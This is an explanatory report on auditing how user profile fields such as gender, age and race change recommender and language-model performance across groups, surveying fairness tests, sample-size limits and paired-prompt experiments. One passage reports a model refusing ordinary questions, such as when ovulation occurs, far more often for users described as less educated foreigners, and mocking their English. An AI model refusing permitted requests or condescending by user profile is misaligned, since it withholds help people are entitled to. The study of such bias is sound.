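Developers can choose the best of the three models for each group, but they should choose on one set of users and confirm the result on another. Otherwise, a chance result can look like an improvement. The kidney test set had only about 400 patients across six groups, so the largest gains measured on it need confirmation.

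If no group gains much, the service can stop collecting the field. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend considering this especially for sensitive information and information that is costly to obtain, such as a medical test result.

A service can also leave the decision to its users. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) describes systems in which people choose whether to report a field each time they need a prediction. Those who decline get the performance of the generic model, so they are no worse off than if the field had never existed. For the choice to be informed, the service also has to tell people how much their group gains by answering.

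### How many users the test needs

Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, summarise the comparison with the generic model in a single number, the *benefit of personalisation*:

Benefit of personalisation = the smallest value of R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) in any group

A positive result means every group gains, and a negative one means at least one group loses. The measure covers rationality but not envy-freeness.

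One example uses census data and adds sex, race and immigration status to a model. In the 24,720 records kept for the audit, overall error fell from 19.5 to 19.3 percent, but six of the eight groups did worse. Error fell by 0.4 points in the largest group, which had 14,939 people, and this offset most of the losses elsewhere. Non-white men who were residents fared worst, with their error rate rising 2.8 points, from 21.6 to 24.4 percent.

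This number becomes hard to estimate as more fields are added. One yes/no field makes two groups, two fields make four, and k fields make 2^k. Each extra field therefore halves the average group size and adds groups in which a loss could go unnoticed.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculated how unreliable the test becomes. An auditor can make two mistakes, approving a field that fails to help some group or rejecting a field that helps every group by at least a chosen amount, ε. The average of the two error probabilities would be 50 percent for a coin toss. For yes/no predictions with d groups of m people each, even the best test faces some situations in which:

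Error probability ≥ ½ × (1 − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) ÷ (2√d))

To bring this lower limit down to 25 percent, each group needs at least ln(d + 1) ÷ ln(1 + ε²) people. For a gain of one percentage point (ε = 0.01), that gives:

| Yes/no fields | Groups | People needed per group | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 22,000 | 176,000 |
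| 5 | 32 | 35,000 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 69,000 | 71 million |

Real profile fields often have more than two values. Two genders, five age bands and twenty occupations make 200 groups, which would need about 10.6 million people in total.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a looser bound. They concluded that 50,000 records could support at most three yes/no fields, and that even data on all 8 billion people on Earth would not be enough for 19. By the stricter calculation, 50,000 records are enough for one field but not two, and data on everyone on Earth would support fewer than 17.

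These figures are for the worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right for every person. In practice, both models usually give most people the same answer. If the models differ in correctness for only one person in ten, the minimum falls to about a tenth as many people. Larger gains also take fewer people to detect. With three fields, a five-point gain needs about 880 people per group instead of 22,000. But reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee a reliable test, because the formula only rules out samples that are too small.

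Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to hospital records, using age and race to help predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. The test set had 13,337 patients in four groups, and they wanted each group to gain at least 0.2 points. The lower limit on the error probability was above 40 percent, so no test could reliably show that every group gained that much. They suggest a developer would probably keep the generic model.

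Among 696 younger non-white patients in the same data, error rose by 2.2 points, or about 15 people. A loss of that size is easier to detect than a gain of 0.2 points, and an auditor should test for it separately, even if they can't prove a small benefit for everyone.

Auditors can make the test more reliable by merging groups, but that can hide harm. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) measured how a personalisation algorithm responded to demographic signals from different types of user. The average effects were close to zero, but their direction differed between user types. Of 252 estimates, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, about twice as many as chance would produce.

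Even a narrow group can contain people with very different experiences. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) criticises group-level audits for assuming that members of a group experience harm in similar ways. The fair use conditions share this limitation because a group can gain on average while some of its members lose.

### Large gaps can remain when no group loses

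A field can pass the test and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose a router answers 90 percent of group A's questions correctly and 60 percent of group B's. If a new field raises A to 95 percent and leaves B at 60, neither group is worse off, but the gap grows from 30 to 35 points.

In the kidney study, adding sex and race reduced the error rate for Black women by 3.5 percentage points, so the personalised model passed the comparison with the generic model for this group. Yet it was still wrong for 55.5 percent of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses groups that both models serve badly, and they present it as a complement to measures that compare groups with each other.

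If an audit also requires equal performance, a developer can meet that requirement by making the service worse for the group it serves best. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk. More white patients then miss follow-up care, and no Black patient benefits.

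Levelling down can happen without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a fairness target. They lose the least accuracy by changing the predictions the model is least sure about, and both groups have such predictions. Raising the worse-served group all the way to the other's level would mean changing more confident predictions, which reduces accuracy more.

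In examples from Mittelstadt and colleagues, two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, narrowed the gap between groups partly by helping the disadvantaged group and partly by reducing performance for the other. A report that gives only the size of the gap would hide that reduction, so auditors should publish each group's result before and after any correction.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A service might have to give every group at least 80 percent correct answers. In the router example, the service would fail this test because group B gets only 60 percent, even though the new field did B no harm. To pass, the company would have to improve B's service, and making A's worse wouldn't help. Someone still has to choose and justify the minimum, and a low one would allow much the same gaps as before.

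The argument against levelling down is weaker when groups share a limited resource. If a company can afford only a certain number of calls to its strong model, sending fewer of group A's requests there lets it send more of group B's. Group B then benefits from A's loss, unlike in the cancer example. A strict rule that no group may lose would block this change and protect whatever advantage A had under the generic router. The auditor should instead report how much each group would gain or lose, and the company should have to justify keeping the existing division of calls as well as changing it.

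## Experiments on recommendation records

Much of what researchers know about unequal service in recommenders comes from experiments on stored records of what people watched or played. These experiments are cheap and easy to repeat because they need no live users. They measure how well a recommender predicts choices people have already made, which is useful but indirect evidence of the quality of the service.

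### Hiding part of each user's history

*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2022) had a typical design. The researchers divided the 6,040 users of a film dataset into five sets of 1,208. For each set in turn, they hid a fifth of the films each person had rated and trained a recommender on the rest of the data, including the full histories of users in the other four sets. The recommender then produced 1,000 suggestions for each person in that set. The researchers scored each list by how high it placed the hidden films, mainly with NDCG, and averaged the scores by demographic group.

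The recommender used *collaborative filtering*, which learns only from who chose what. It never received anyone's gender, age or country, and these fields were used only to audit its recommendations across groups. This design can show whether a recommender already serves groups unequally, but not whether adding a profile field would help them.

The film dataset, *MovieLens-1M*, comes from a recommendation site run by university researchers. Its users joined in 2000 and reported their gender, age band, occupation and postcode. Most music datasets with demographic information come from Last.fm, which logs what its users play. The largest in the table, LFM-2b, covers 2005 to 2020. Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021) released it with *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*.

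| | MovieLens-1M | Last.fm 360K | LFM-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,040 | 358,868 | 120,322 |
| Records | 1 million film ratings | Each user's most-played artists | 2 billion plays |
| Women, among users with a known gender | 28% | 26% | 28% |
| Location | Postcode | Country | Country |

All three datasets have at least five men for every two women. In LFM-2b, four in five users with a known age are under 30, and only about half of all users have a usable gender, age or country on record.

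### Gaps by age, gender and country

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment of this kind on film and music data. Accuracy differed between demographic groups in both datasets, and the differences sometimes, but not always, corresponded to group size.

In a 2021 preprint, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson repeated the experiment with a different recommender. They report that the original study found a gender gap in the film data and an age gap in the music data, although their abstract also mentions a gender gap in music. In their own experiment, they found both gaps in both datasets. The p-values below, from their preprint, give the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the recommender served all the groups equally well.

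| Comparison | Higher NDCG for | p-value | Also significant on two other measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, films | Younger users | Below 0.00001 | On one |
| Age, music | Younger users | 0.00001 | On both |
| Gender, films | Men | Below 0.00001 | On one |
| Gender, music | Men | 0.0007 | On neither |
| Country by number of users, music | Countries with more users | Below 0.00001 | On both |
| Country by GDP per person, music | No matching trend | 0.0003 | On neither |

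These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but a low p-value doesn't mean a gap is large. The music experiment used five samples of 5,000 users, enough for even a small difference to be statistically significant, and the study shows the group averages only in charts.

The gender gap in music is the least certain of the main results. The NDCG scores covered a list of 1,000 suggestions, whereas both of the other measures depend mostly on the top of the list, and one counts only the position of the first correct suggestion. The gap may therefore be mainly far down the list, where few listeners would notice it.

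In the music data, accuracy differed between the original age bands but showed no steady trend, and some of those bands held very few people. When Neophytou and colleagues regrouped the listeners into seven bands of similar size, accuracy fell gradually with age. But the oldest band started at 34, so the trend provides little evidence about people in their sixties.

The researchers also grouped users by the last digit of their user ID, which should have no effect on accuracy, and found no significant differences. Any auditor can easily add this check, and a gap between such meaningless groups would mean that something is wrong with the test.

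### Activity and a taste for popular items

Women and older people might get worse recommendations because of who they are, or because they use the service differently. To investigate, Neophytou and colleagues trained a second model to predict each user's NDCG from age, gender, country, activity and taste for popular items. They measured this taste with a *pop-index*, the largest number p for which p percent of the artists a listener plays are each played by at least p percent of other users.

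Activity was the best predictor of accuracy in both datasets, followed by the pop-index. Age, country and gender mattered less. More active users generally got better recommendations, probably because the recommender had more to learn from. In the film data, people with popular tastes also did better. In the music data, accuracy was highest for listeners with either very popular or very unusual tastes.

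Activity also differed by age and gender. The researchers sorted the music users into seven activity bands. Among those aged 34 and over, 24 percent were in the least active band and 9 percent in the most active. For users aged 18 and under, the figures were 11 and 17 percent. The difference between women and men was smaller, with 11 percent of women and 16 percent of men in the most active band.

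Differences in how often men and women use a service can produce a gap in their average scores. Suppose a recommender scores 0.40 for heavy users and 0.30 for light users, regardless of gender. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women are heavy users, men average 0.36 and women 0.34. The gap disappears when the auditor compares women and men who use the service equally often.

If women use the service less for reasons unrelated to its quality, activity is a *confounder*. The auditor should then adjust for it and can conclude that gender doesn't matter. But perhaps women use the service less because its early suggestions were poor. Low activity is then an effect of bad service, and adjusting for it would remove part of the harm from the audit. Neophytou and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which a small initial gap drives some users away, leaving the recommender with less data about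 people like them and widening the gap.

People who leave a service can also distort the comparison. The researchers cite a study of search engines that found dissatisfied people may keep using a poor engine only for easy searches. Those searches succeed, so these people look well served. A similar effect may explain why the least active music listeners got better scores than slightly more active ones.

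Auditors should therefore report the gap both with and without an adjustment for activity. The unadjusted figure shows who gets worse recommendations, while the adjusted one gives a clue to the cause. Old records can't settle which explanation is right. To find out, a service would have to change the recommendations some users see and check whether their activity changes.

### Copying women's records to balance the data

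If a recommender performs worse for women because it was trained mostly on men's data, a simple remedy is to balance the data. Melchiorre and colleagues tested this remedy on LFM-2b with several collaborative-filtering algorithms, after confirming that performance differed significantly between women and men.

They also tested whether the algorithms made the imbalance in the data worse. Their *compounding factor* compares each group's share of the total score with its share of the users. If women make up 28 percent of users and average 0.17, while men average 0.20, women receive about 25 percent of the total score, so the algorithm has added to their disadvantage.

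The researchers repeated women's records until the training set had as many women as men. This narrowed the gaps only slightly, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. One likely reason for the small improvement is that copies give women's choices more weight but add no new information about what women like. Women in the dataset had also played fewer tracks than men, an average of 20,668 compared with 30,641. Part of the gap may come from this difference in activity, which remains because copying records doesn't lengthen anyone's history.

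### Gaps that averages hide

Equal average accuracy can hide differences in what each group receives. *Unmasking Gender Bias in Recommendation Systems and Enhancing Category-Aware Fairness* (Kheya, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) compared the top ten films that four algorithms recommended to women and men. The share of correct suggestions was similar for both, but all four recommended romances more often to women and action films more often to men.

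This pattern may be fair, because women and men in the data do choose different films. Kheya and colleagues accept that recommendations should reflect people's tastes, but they worry that a man who watches mostly action films and some romances will gradually stop being recommended romances. To detect this, an auditor needs to compare the recommendations in each genre with what people wanted.

In *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) first simulated a job site with 8,000 users and 300 vacancies, in which women and men had the same interests. They then deleted some of the women's recorded interest in managerial jobs and some of the men's in administrative jobs, and trained recommenders on the incomplete records without giving them gender as an input.

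The overall accuracy gap between women and men stayed close to zero no matter how much of this interest the researchers deleted. But women got worse recommendations for managerial jobs and men got worse ones for administrative jobs, and the two gaps cancelled out in the average. A rule requiring equal overall accuracy had no effect because the recommenders already met it.

The researchers could see these gaps because they had created the simulated users and knew their true interests, whereas a real auditor has only the records. If the site never recorded a woman's interest in a managerial job, an audit won't count failing to recommend it as an error, and breaking the results down by job type won't reveal the gap.

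Taturyan and colleagues also tested their method on 5,018 MovieLens users and six film genres. The method combines several existing recommenders to narrow the gap in each genre while keeping that genre's accuracy close to a target. It narrowed every gap and changed accuracy by less than 10 percent in every genre. An earlier method by Kheya and colleagues, which doesn't consider whether the recommended films are relevant, closed the gap in romance by halving accuracy for women. This is an example of the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe.

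In the film data, romances made up 40 percent of women's relevant films and 28 percent of men's. The measure divides the credit for relevant romances by the best score a user could get across all genres, so even a perfect recommender would show a higher figure for women. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that a genre gap may partly reflect differences in interest. They also describe an alternative that compares only people interested in a genre and scores each list against the best possible one for that genre. That version suits an auditor who wants to know whether women and men who like romances get equally good suggestions.

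### Removing gender and age from a model's internal profile

A recommender can learn a person's gender without being given it. Many recommenders use each user's history to summarise their tastes as a list of numbers, called a *representation*. *Deep Learning feature selection to unhide demographic recommender systems factors* (2020) reports that representations learned from film ratings encode both gender and age.

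Some developers try to remove information about gender and age from a recommender's representations of its users. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (2018) trains a second component to predict gender and age from the representation, while adjusting the representation so that these predictions fail but the recommendations remain good. In its data, always guessing the largest group would be right 71.7 percent of the time for gender and 34.7 percent for age. After the training, predictions based on the representation were about as accurate as those guesses.

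Vassøy, Kille and Langseth examined whether this makes the recommendations themselves more alike in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (March 2026). They tried to predict the gender and age of MovieLens users, first from the representation and then from the top 40 recommendations. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the groups.

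Removing the information made recommendations more alike across groups, but the representation's score did not reliably indicate the size of this effect. Recommendations could score close to 0.5 while the representation still scored around 0.6. Developers who kept removing information beyond that point would risk losing accuracy for no benefit. Two models whose representations had the same score could also differ considerably in how much their recommendations revealed.

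Vassøy and colleagues also question earlier reports of perfect removal. Researchers often test a model on the users it was trained on, and a model can learn to hide those users' traits but fail to hide the traits of new users. When they tested only on new users, their best model reached about 0.6 for both gender and age.

Even a simple rule that ignores gender can give women and men different recommendations. Suppose a service recommends the most popular films that each user hasn't seen. If more women than men have watched a popular romance, the service will recommend it more often to men.

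These results concern similarity, and the study doesn't compare accuracy between groups. If women and men want different films, making their lists more alike could leave either group worse off. Vassøy and colleagues suggest that similarity suits cases where the records exaggerate real differences, such as career recommendations based on historically gendered jobs. When the preferences are real, they consider equal performance the better aim. A developer who removes gender from a representation therefore still has to measure accuracy separately for women and men.

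### Adding a profile field

A pre-use audit needs to compare accuracy for every group with and without gender, age, occupation or location as an input. Few experiments on recommendation records do this. Occupation gets especially little attention. MovieLens-1M includes it, but Neophytou and colleagues didn't use it in their comparisons.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Music recommender systems and children*, Bosch (2025) trained a music recommender on the 2012 listening records of 4,407 Last.fm users under 18, then added profile fields. Adding country lowered accuracy by 4.6 percent, age by 8.3 percent and gender by 9.4 percent, but adding all three together lowered it by only 2 percent. Some of these differences may come from chance in training, since each field did more harm alone than all three did together. Bosch cites a 2016 study in which such fields improved recommendations for a general,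 mostly adult audience.

A field's usefulness also depended on the other inputs. NDCG rose by 11.8 percent when Bosch gave the recommender a measure of how widely each child explored new music, and by 15.9 percent when the recommender also had the child's gender. An auditor should therefore test a field in the model the company plans to use, because a test on a simpler version can give the opposite result.

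The best single addition was a measure of how often children replayed their favourite songs, which raised NDCG by 18.1 percent. When a company claims it needs gender or age to personalise a service, an auditor can ask whether behavioural data like this would work as well or better. But the thesis reports only averages over all the children, so it doesn't show whether girls or boys gained or lost more from any of these inputs.

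In *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents*, Schedl and Bauer (2017) tailored Last.fm recommendations to young listeners. Accuracy improved in all four age groups from 6 to 18 but fell for adults. A service could therefore give the tailored recommendations only to young listeners and the general ones to adults.

### What film and music records leave out

The people in these datasets chose to join a film site or a music service, and the researchers then kept the more active ones. Everyone in MovieLens-1M had rated at least 20 films. Neophytou and colleagues dropped the roughly one-tenth of music users who had 40 or fewer artists in their records. New and occasional users are therefore largely missing, even though a service has the most reason to use age or gender for them because it knows little else about them.

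The records are also old. Someone who was 25 to 34 when they joined MovieLens in 2000 is now in their fifties, and their tastes and the ways people find films have changed. The newer music results are hard to check because LFM-2b is no longer online. According to Bosch, its creators withdrew it over licensing problems.

A result that holds in both film and music data may not apply elsewhere. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) note that children's genre choices differ from those of mainstream users in both MovieLens and LFM-2b, but say it is unclear whether this is a broader trend. A narrow sample can also hide differences between age groups. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) describes a study that reported that age made no difference to the accuracy of recommendations, but all its participants were students of nearly the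 same age.

Film and music records are even weaker evidence about services that don't recommend anything. Older users' lower scores on MovieLens don't show whether they would wait longer in a bank's telephone queue, or whether a router would send their questions to a weaker model. To find out, the bank would need its own records of waiting times, unresolved problems and repeat calls, along with each caller's age group.

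## Experiments that change the profile a language model is given

Stored records can show that one group gets worse recommendations, but rarely why, because the groups also differ in what they watch and how often. With a language model, an auditor can isolate the effect of a profile field by running a *paired test*, which means sending the same request twice with one statement about the user changed and comparing the answers.

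### How a paired test works

OpenAI researchers used this method to find out whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, worked roughly as follows:

1. They collected the first messages of real conversations. They left out later messages because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else.
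2. They kept each request the same and changed only the stored name, for example from Melissa to Anthony. They used 30 names to compare genders, so that one unusual name couldn't decide the result.
3. They generated answers for two random names from each group, which gave four comparisons per request.
4. They had another model, GPT-4o, compare the answers without telling it who had received which. When it had this information, it labelled almost every difference a harmful stereotype.
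5. They subtracted the differences that chance alone would produce.

The last step matters because language models often give different answers to an identical request. Suppose a model suggests engineering projects half the time and education projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman education, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore calculated:

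Net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

Here the net rate is 25 − 25 = 0 percent. If men got engineering 60 percent of the time and women 40 percent, the shares would be 36 and 16 percent, for a net rate of 20 percent.

For lists of recommendations, the auditor can run the neutral request twice. If the two neutral lists share 18 of 25 titles, and a neutral list shares 15 with a profile list, the profile accounts for a difference of only about three titles.

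An auditor also needs to test many different requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, men's and women's names led to different mixes of answers to a request for project ideas. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the difference disappear.

### How much stated traits change recommendations

Sah, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairEval*, tested eight traits on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The neutral request named a film director or musician whom the user liked and asked for recommendations. Other versions added a trait, such as the user's gender or job. The researchers used 1,000 directors and 1,000 musicians, and measured how much the lists overlapped:

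Jaccard similarity = titles on both lists ÷ titles on either list

If two lists of 25 share 15 titles, the similarity is 15/35 = 0.43. The table shows GPT-4o's film results. For each field, such as occupation, it gives the values that changed the list least and most. The last column converts the lower similarity into an approximate number of shared titles.

| Field | Similarity, least change | Similarity, most change | Gap | Titles shared out of 25, most change |
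|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Race | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 13 |
| Occupation | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 15 |
| Continent | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 15 |
| Country | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 15 |
| Gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Age | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Body type | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 17 |

Religion changed the lists most. Occupation and country had wider gaps than gender and age, so an audit limited to gender and age would have missed the larger effects. In music, GPT-4o's lists were more stable, and the gaps for occupation, country, gender and age were all between 0.04 and 0.06. Religion also had the widest gap for Gemini, but the Gemini results contain errors, including minimum scores higher than the maximum.

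Even including body type in the profile, which reveals little about taste in films, changed seven or eight of the 25 titles. Some of this is probably random variation, but we can't tell how much because the published results don't include the overlap between two neutral lists. The differences between values of the same field are more informative, because random variation should affect both values about equally.

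### Personalisation or stereotyping

An earlier benchmark, FaiRLLM, treats a changed recommendation list as a sign of unfairness. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that the new list may suit the user better. Suppose a woman who has watched action films for years mentions her gender and starts getting romances. The similarity score between the old and new lists can't show whether the model has personalised her list successfully or replaced her tastes with a stereotype, because the score is the same whether or not she enjoys the romances.

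Deldjoo and Di Noia used prompts based on 150 film users and 150 music users. Each prompt included ten items from the user's history and either no trait, the user's gender, their age group or both. The researchers first compared all the titles on the resulting lists, then only those that also appeared in the user's later records. The table shows how similar the film lists from prompts with no trait were to those from prompts that included gender.

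| Films taken from the history | All titles: men | All titles: women | Gap | Later chosen: men | Later chosen: women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Top-rated | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Most recent | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The table gives only weak support for Deldjoo and Di Noia's conclusion that unfairness looks much smaller when the comparison takes users' preferences into account. With random histories, the gap was 21 times as large on the preference measure as on the measure that ignores preferences. With top-rated histories, the gap was smaller on the preference measure, but all the preference scores are close to zero, which leaves little room for a gap. As a share of the men's score, this gap rose from 9 to 22 percent.

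Combining traits increased the gap. With top-rated histories, the gap was 0.064 for gender, 0.079 for age and 0.129 across the six combinations of the two. The model may have relied more on stereotypes when given both traits. But the six groups averaged only 25 members each, so chance may have widened the gap.

The preference measure also doesn't show which list was better, because it still compares the lists with each other. Suppose the neutral list contains one film that a woman later watches, and the list based on her gender contains three different ones. The overlap is zero, which looks unfair, even though she has gained two films she wanted. A measure of benefit would count the successes on each list:

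Change in benefit = wanted titles with the field − wanted titles without it

This checks rationality, one of the two fair use conditions. Changing her stated gender to male would check the other, envy-freeness.

A live trial gives better evidence than old records, which are incomplete. The service could randomly choose which list to show each user and record what people finish watching, or show users both lists unlabelled and ask which they prefer. It should also check the results for subgroups, such as women who mostly watch action films.

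Indirect measures of benefit can contradict each other. *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) inferred users' personalities from the genres they watched or listened to, then checked whether recommendations fitted those personalities. When the prompt described the user's personality, one measure of fit for DeepSeek's film recommendations rose from 0.28 to 0.85, while another fell from 0.71 to 0.34. The study used only five film users and five music users, and neither measure shows whether the users would have liked the recommendations.

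Recommendations made without a profile can also favour one group. For *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for universities or neighbourhoods. Some stated the user's race, some hinted at it and others gave no clue. Stating that the user was Black, Hispanic or Asian led to recommendations of places where more people of that race lived or studied. Hints had a smaller effect. Recommendations for white users hardly changed, because the default ones already resembled them. Auditors who treated the default as fair would miss this advantage for white users.

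A Black student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want to hear about historically Black universities, but one who only mentions volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities hasn't asked for that. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should tell users when the user's identity has influenced a recommendation. The models they tested didn't do this reliably even when asked, so an auditor can't rely on a model's own explanation.

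The same ambiguity arises in programming. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, included text in the user's native language in its code 31.1 percent of the time on easy tasks and 17.6 percent of the time on hard ones. A Spanish developer might welcome comments in Spanish, but colleagues who can't read them might not.

Measuring benefit can miss stereotyping. If a chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John, both may be satisfied, yet at scale such advice would reinforce a stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues therefore counted harmful stereotypes separately from quality. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1 percent of random chats for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1 percent for the newer models. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with people's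 for gender (0.86) but poorly for comparisons between Hispanic and White users (0.34).

### Accuracy for users described as less educated or foreign

Factual questions avoid most of this dispute, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Before each question, they added a short biography that indicated the user's education, English proficiency or country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in an experiment with four biographies. The two biographies for each country had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education.

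| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
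| Llama 3-8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on science questions was 25.5 percentage points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the more educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Adding any biography, even the educated American's, lowered Llama 3-8B's accuracy on science questions but slightly raised it on questions about misconceptions. The effect depends heavily on the model, so an auditor can't assume that one model's result applies to another.

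The effect also depends on which biography the model is given. With a different set of biographies, GPT-4's science score fell from 96.2 percent to between 93.1 and 94.1 percent for all six less educated users. Llama 3-8B lost no accuracy on science when the biographies came from real PhD students' web pages, with the names and institutions changed. A better test would use several biographies for each group, plus a neutral one of similar length to measure the effect of adding any biography.

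Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested biographies that differed only in the name. Across three countries, Claude 3 Opus correctly answered an average of 79.5 percent of the misconception questions for educated men and 77.4 percent for educated women. The gap was statistically significant, but the study used only one man's and one woman's name per country, so the difference could reflect those names rather than gender.

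Refusals explain part of Claude's lower accuracy. It refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no biography. In one case, it wouldn't say when ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about the user's hobbies instead. Some replies imitated broken English. An audit that measures only accuracy would not detect this condescension.

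The researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures. One describes Alexei, a Russian villager who writes broken English, fishes and repairs old cars. The study is good evidence that a profile can lower accuracy, but such exaggerated profiles are a poor guide to how much accuracy real users lose.

*StabilityBench* (2026) reports that social and demographic cues consistently made some answers worse, even in leading models, though it can't fully separate the effect of the cues from that of longer conversations. Overall accuracy can hide such harm. If adding a profile turns 40 correct answers into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into correct ones, the total doesn't change, but 40 users get worse answers. An auditor should count changes in both directions and compare them with the number that occur when the same request is repeated.

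OpenAI's study of names found no significant difference in accuracy, clarity or overall quality by gender or race. This doesn't contradict the results for Claude 3 Opus, because a first name reveals much less than a biography. OpenAI also used GPT-4o to grade the answers instead of checking them against an answer key, so the study may have missed some errors.

### Traits that a user's wording suggests

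A user's wording can suggest where they come from even if they don't say so. Haq and Saldías (2026) followed up the work of Poole-Dayan and colleagues in *Dialect vs Demographics* by testing whether models respond differently to a stated identity and an implied one. They asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man. Others gave no description but used African American English, Singapore English or standard American English.

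When the prompt stated that the user was Black, the model refused more often and its answers were less like the original Wikipedia text, whereas prompts written in dialect led to fewer refusals and answers closer to that text. An auditor who tests only stated traits could therefore be misled about users whose wording suggests the same trait. But similarity to Wikipedia is a weak measure of quality, since a different sentence can be equally correct. The researchers also used a language model to help write the dialect prompts, so real speakers might get different results.

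Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had a language model rewrite requests as if they came from White women, White men, Black women or Black men. A second model, OpenThinker2-7B, then used census data to predict people's incomes. It was right 70 percent of the time when the request's supposed writer was a White woman or a White man, 75 percent when it was a Black man and 60 percent when it was a Black woman.

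For open-ended requests, the researchers sorted the answers into four clusters by meaning and compared how each group's answers were spread across them. A *divergence* of zero means two groups' answers were spread identically. Most values were between 0.14 and 0.22, and the highest was 0.28.

One remedy, *majority voting*, rewrites a request several times and keeps the most common answer. On the income questions, it reduced the largest divergence from 0.16 to about 0.09. A second, *prompt neutralisation*, removes signs of the user's identity before the model answers. Combined with several rewrites of each request, it reduced the largest divergence on open-ended requests from 0.28 to 0.22, and many values fell to 0.17 or below.

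Both remedies make answers more alike, but not necessarily better. If most of the answers to a question are wrong, majority voting will select a wrong one for every group. Neutralisation can remove details the user wanted the model to consider, and the results of Kantharuban and colleagues suggest the default answers it leaves may suit White users best. A language model imitated the groups' styles, so the study doesn't show how large the differences are for real Black or White users.

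### From a stated profile to a stored field

A stored profile field differs from most of the statements in these experiments. It may contain only "age: 63" or "occupation: nurse", without hobbies, dialect or broken English. The user may have entered it months earlier for another purpose, or the service may have guessed it wrongly. *FairEval* put the trait in the request itself, as in "I am a female fan of" a director, which may encourage a model to use it.

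Eloundou and colleagues came closer to real use by testing two ways ChatGPT stores information about users. Custom Instructions contain what users write about themselves, while Memory saves details from earlier chats. With Custom Instructions, ChatGPT also received a message saying that the profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests and that it should mention the profile only when directly relevant. The tasks with the most stereotypes were largely the same for both features, but stereotype rates were about twice as high with Memory.

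How a service stores and presents a field can change the result. An auditor should insert the field exactly as the live service would, including the surrounding instructions, and repeat the test when the model or those instructions change. If a router also uses the field to choose a model, the test should include the router, because testing one model alone would miss any change in which model answers.

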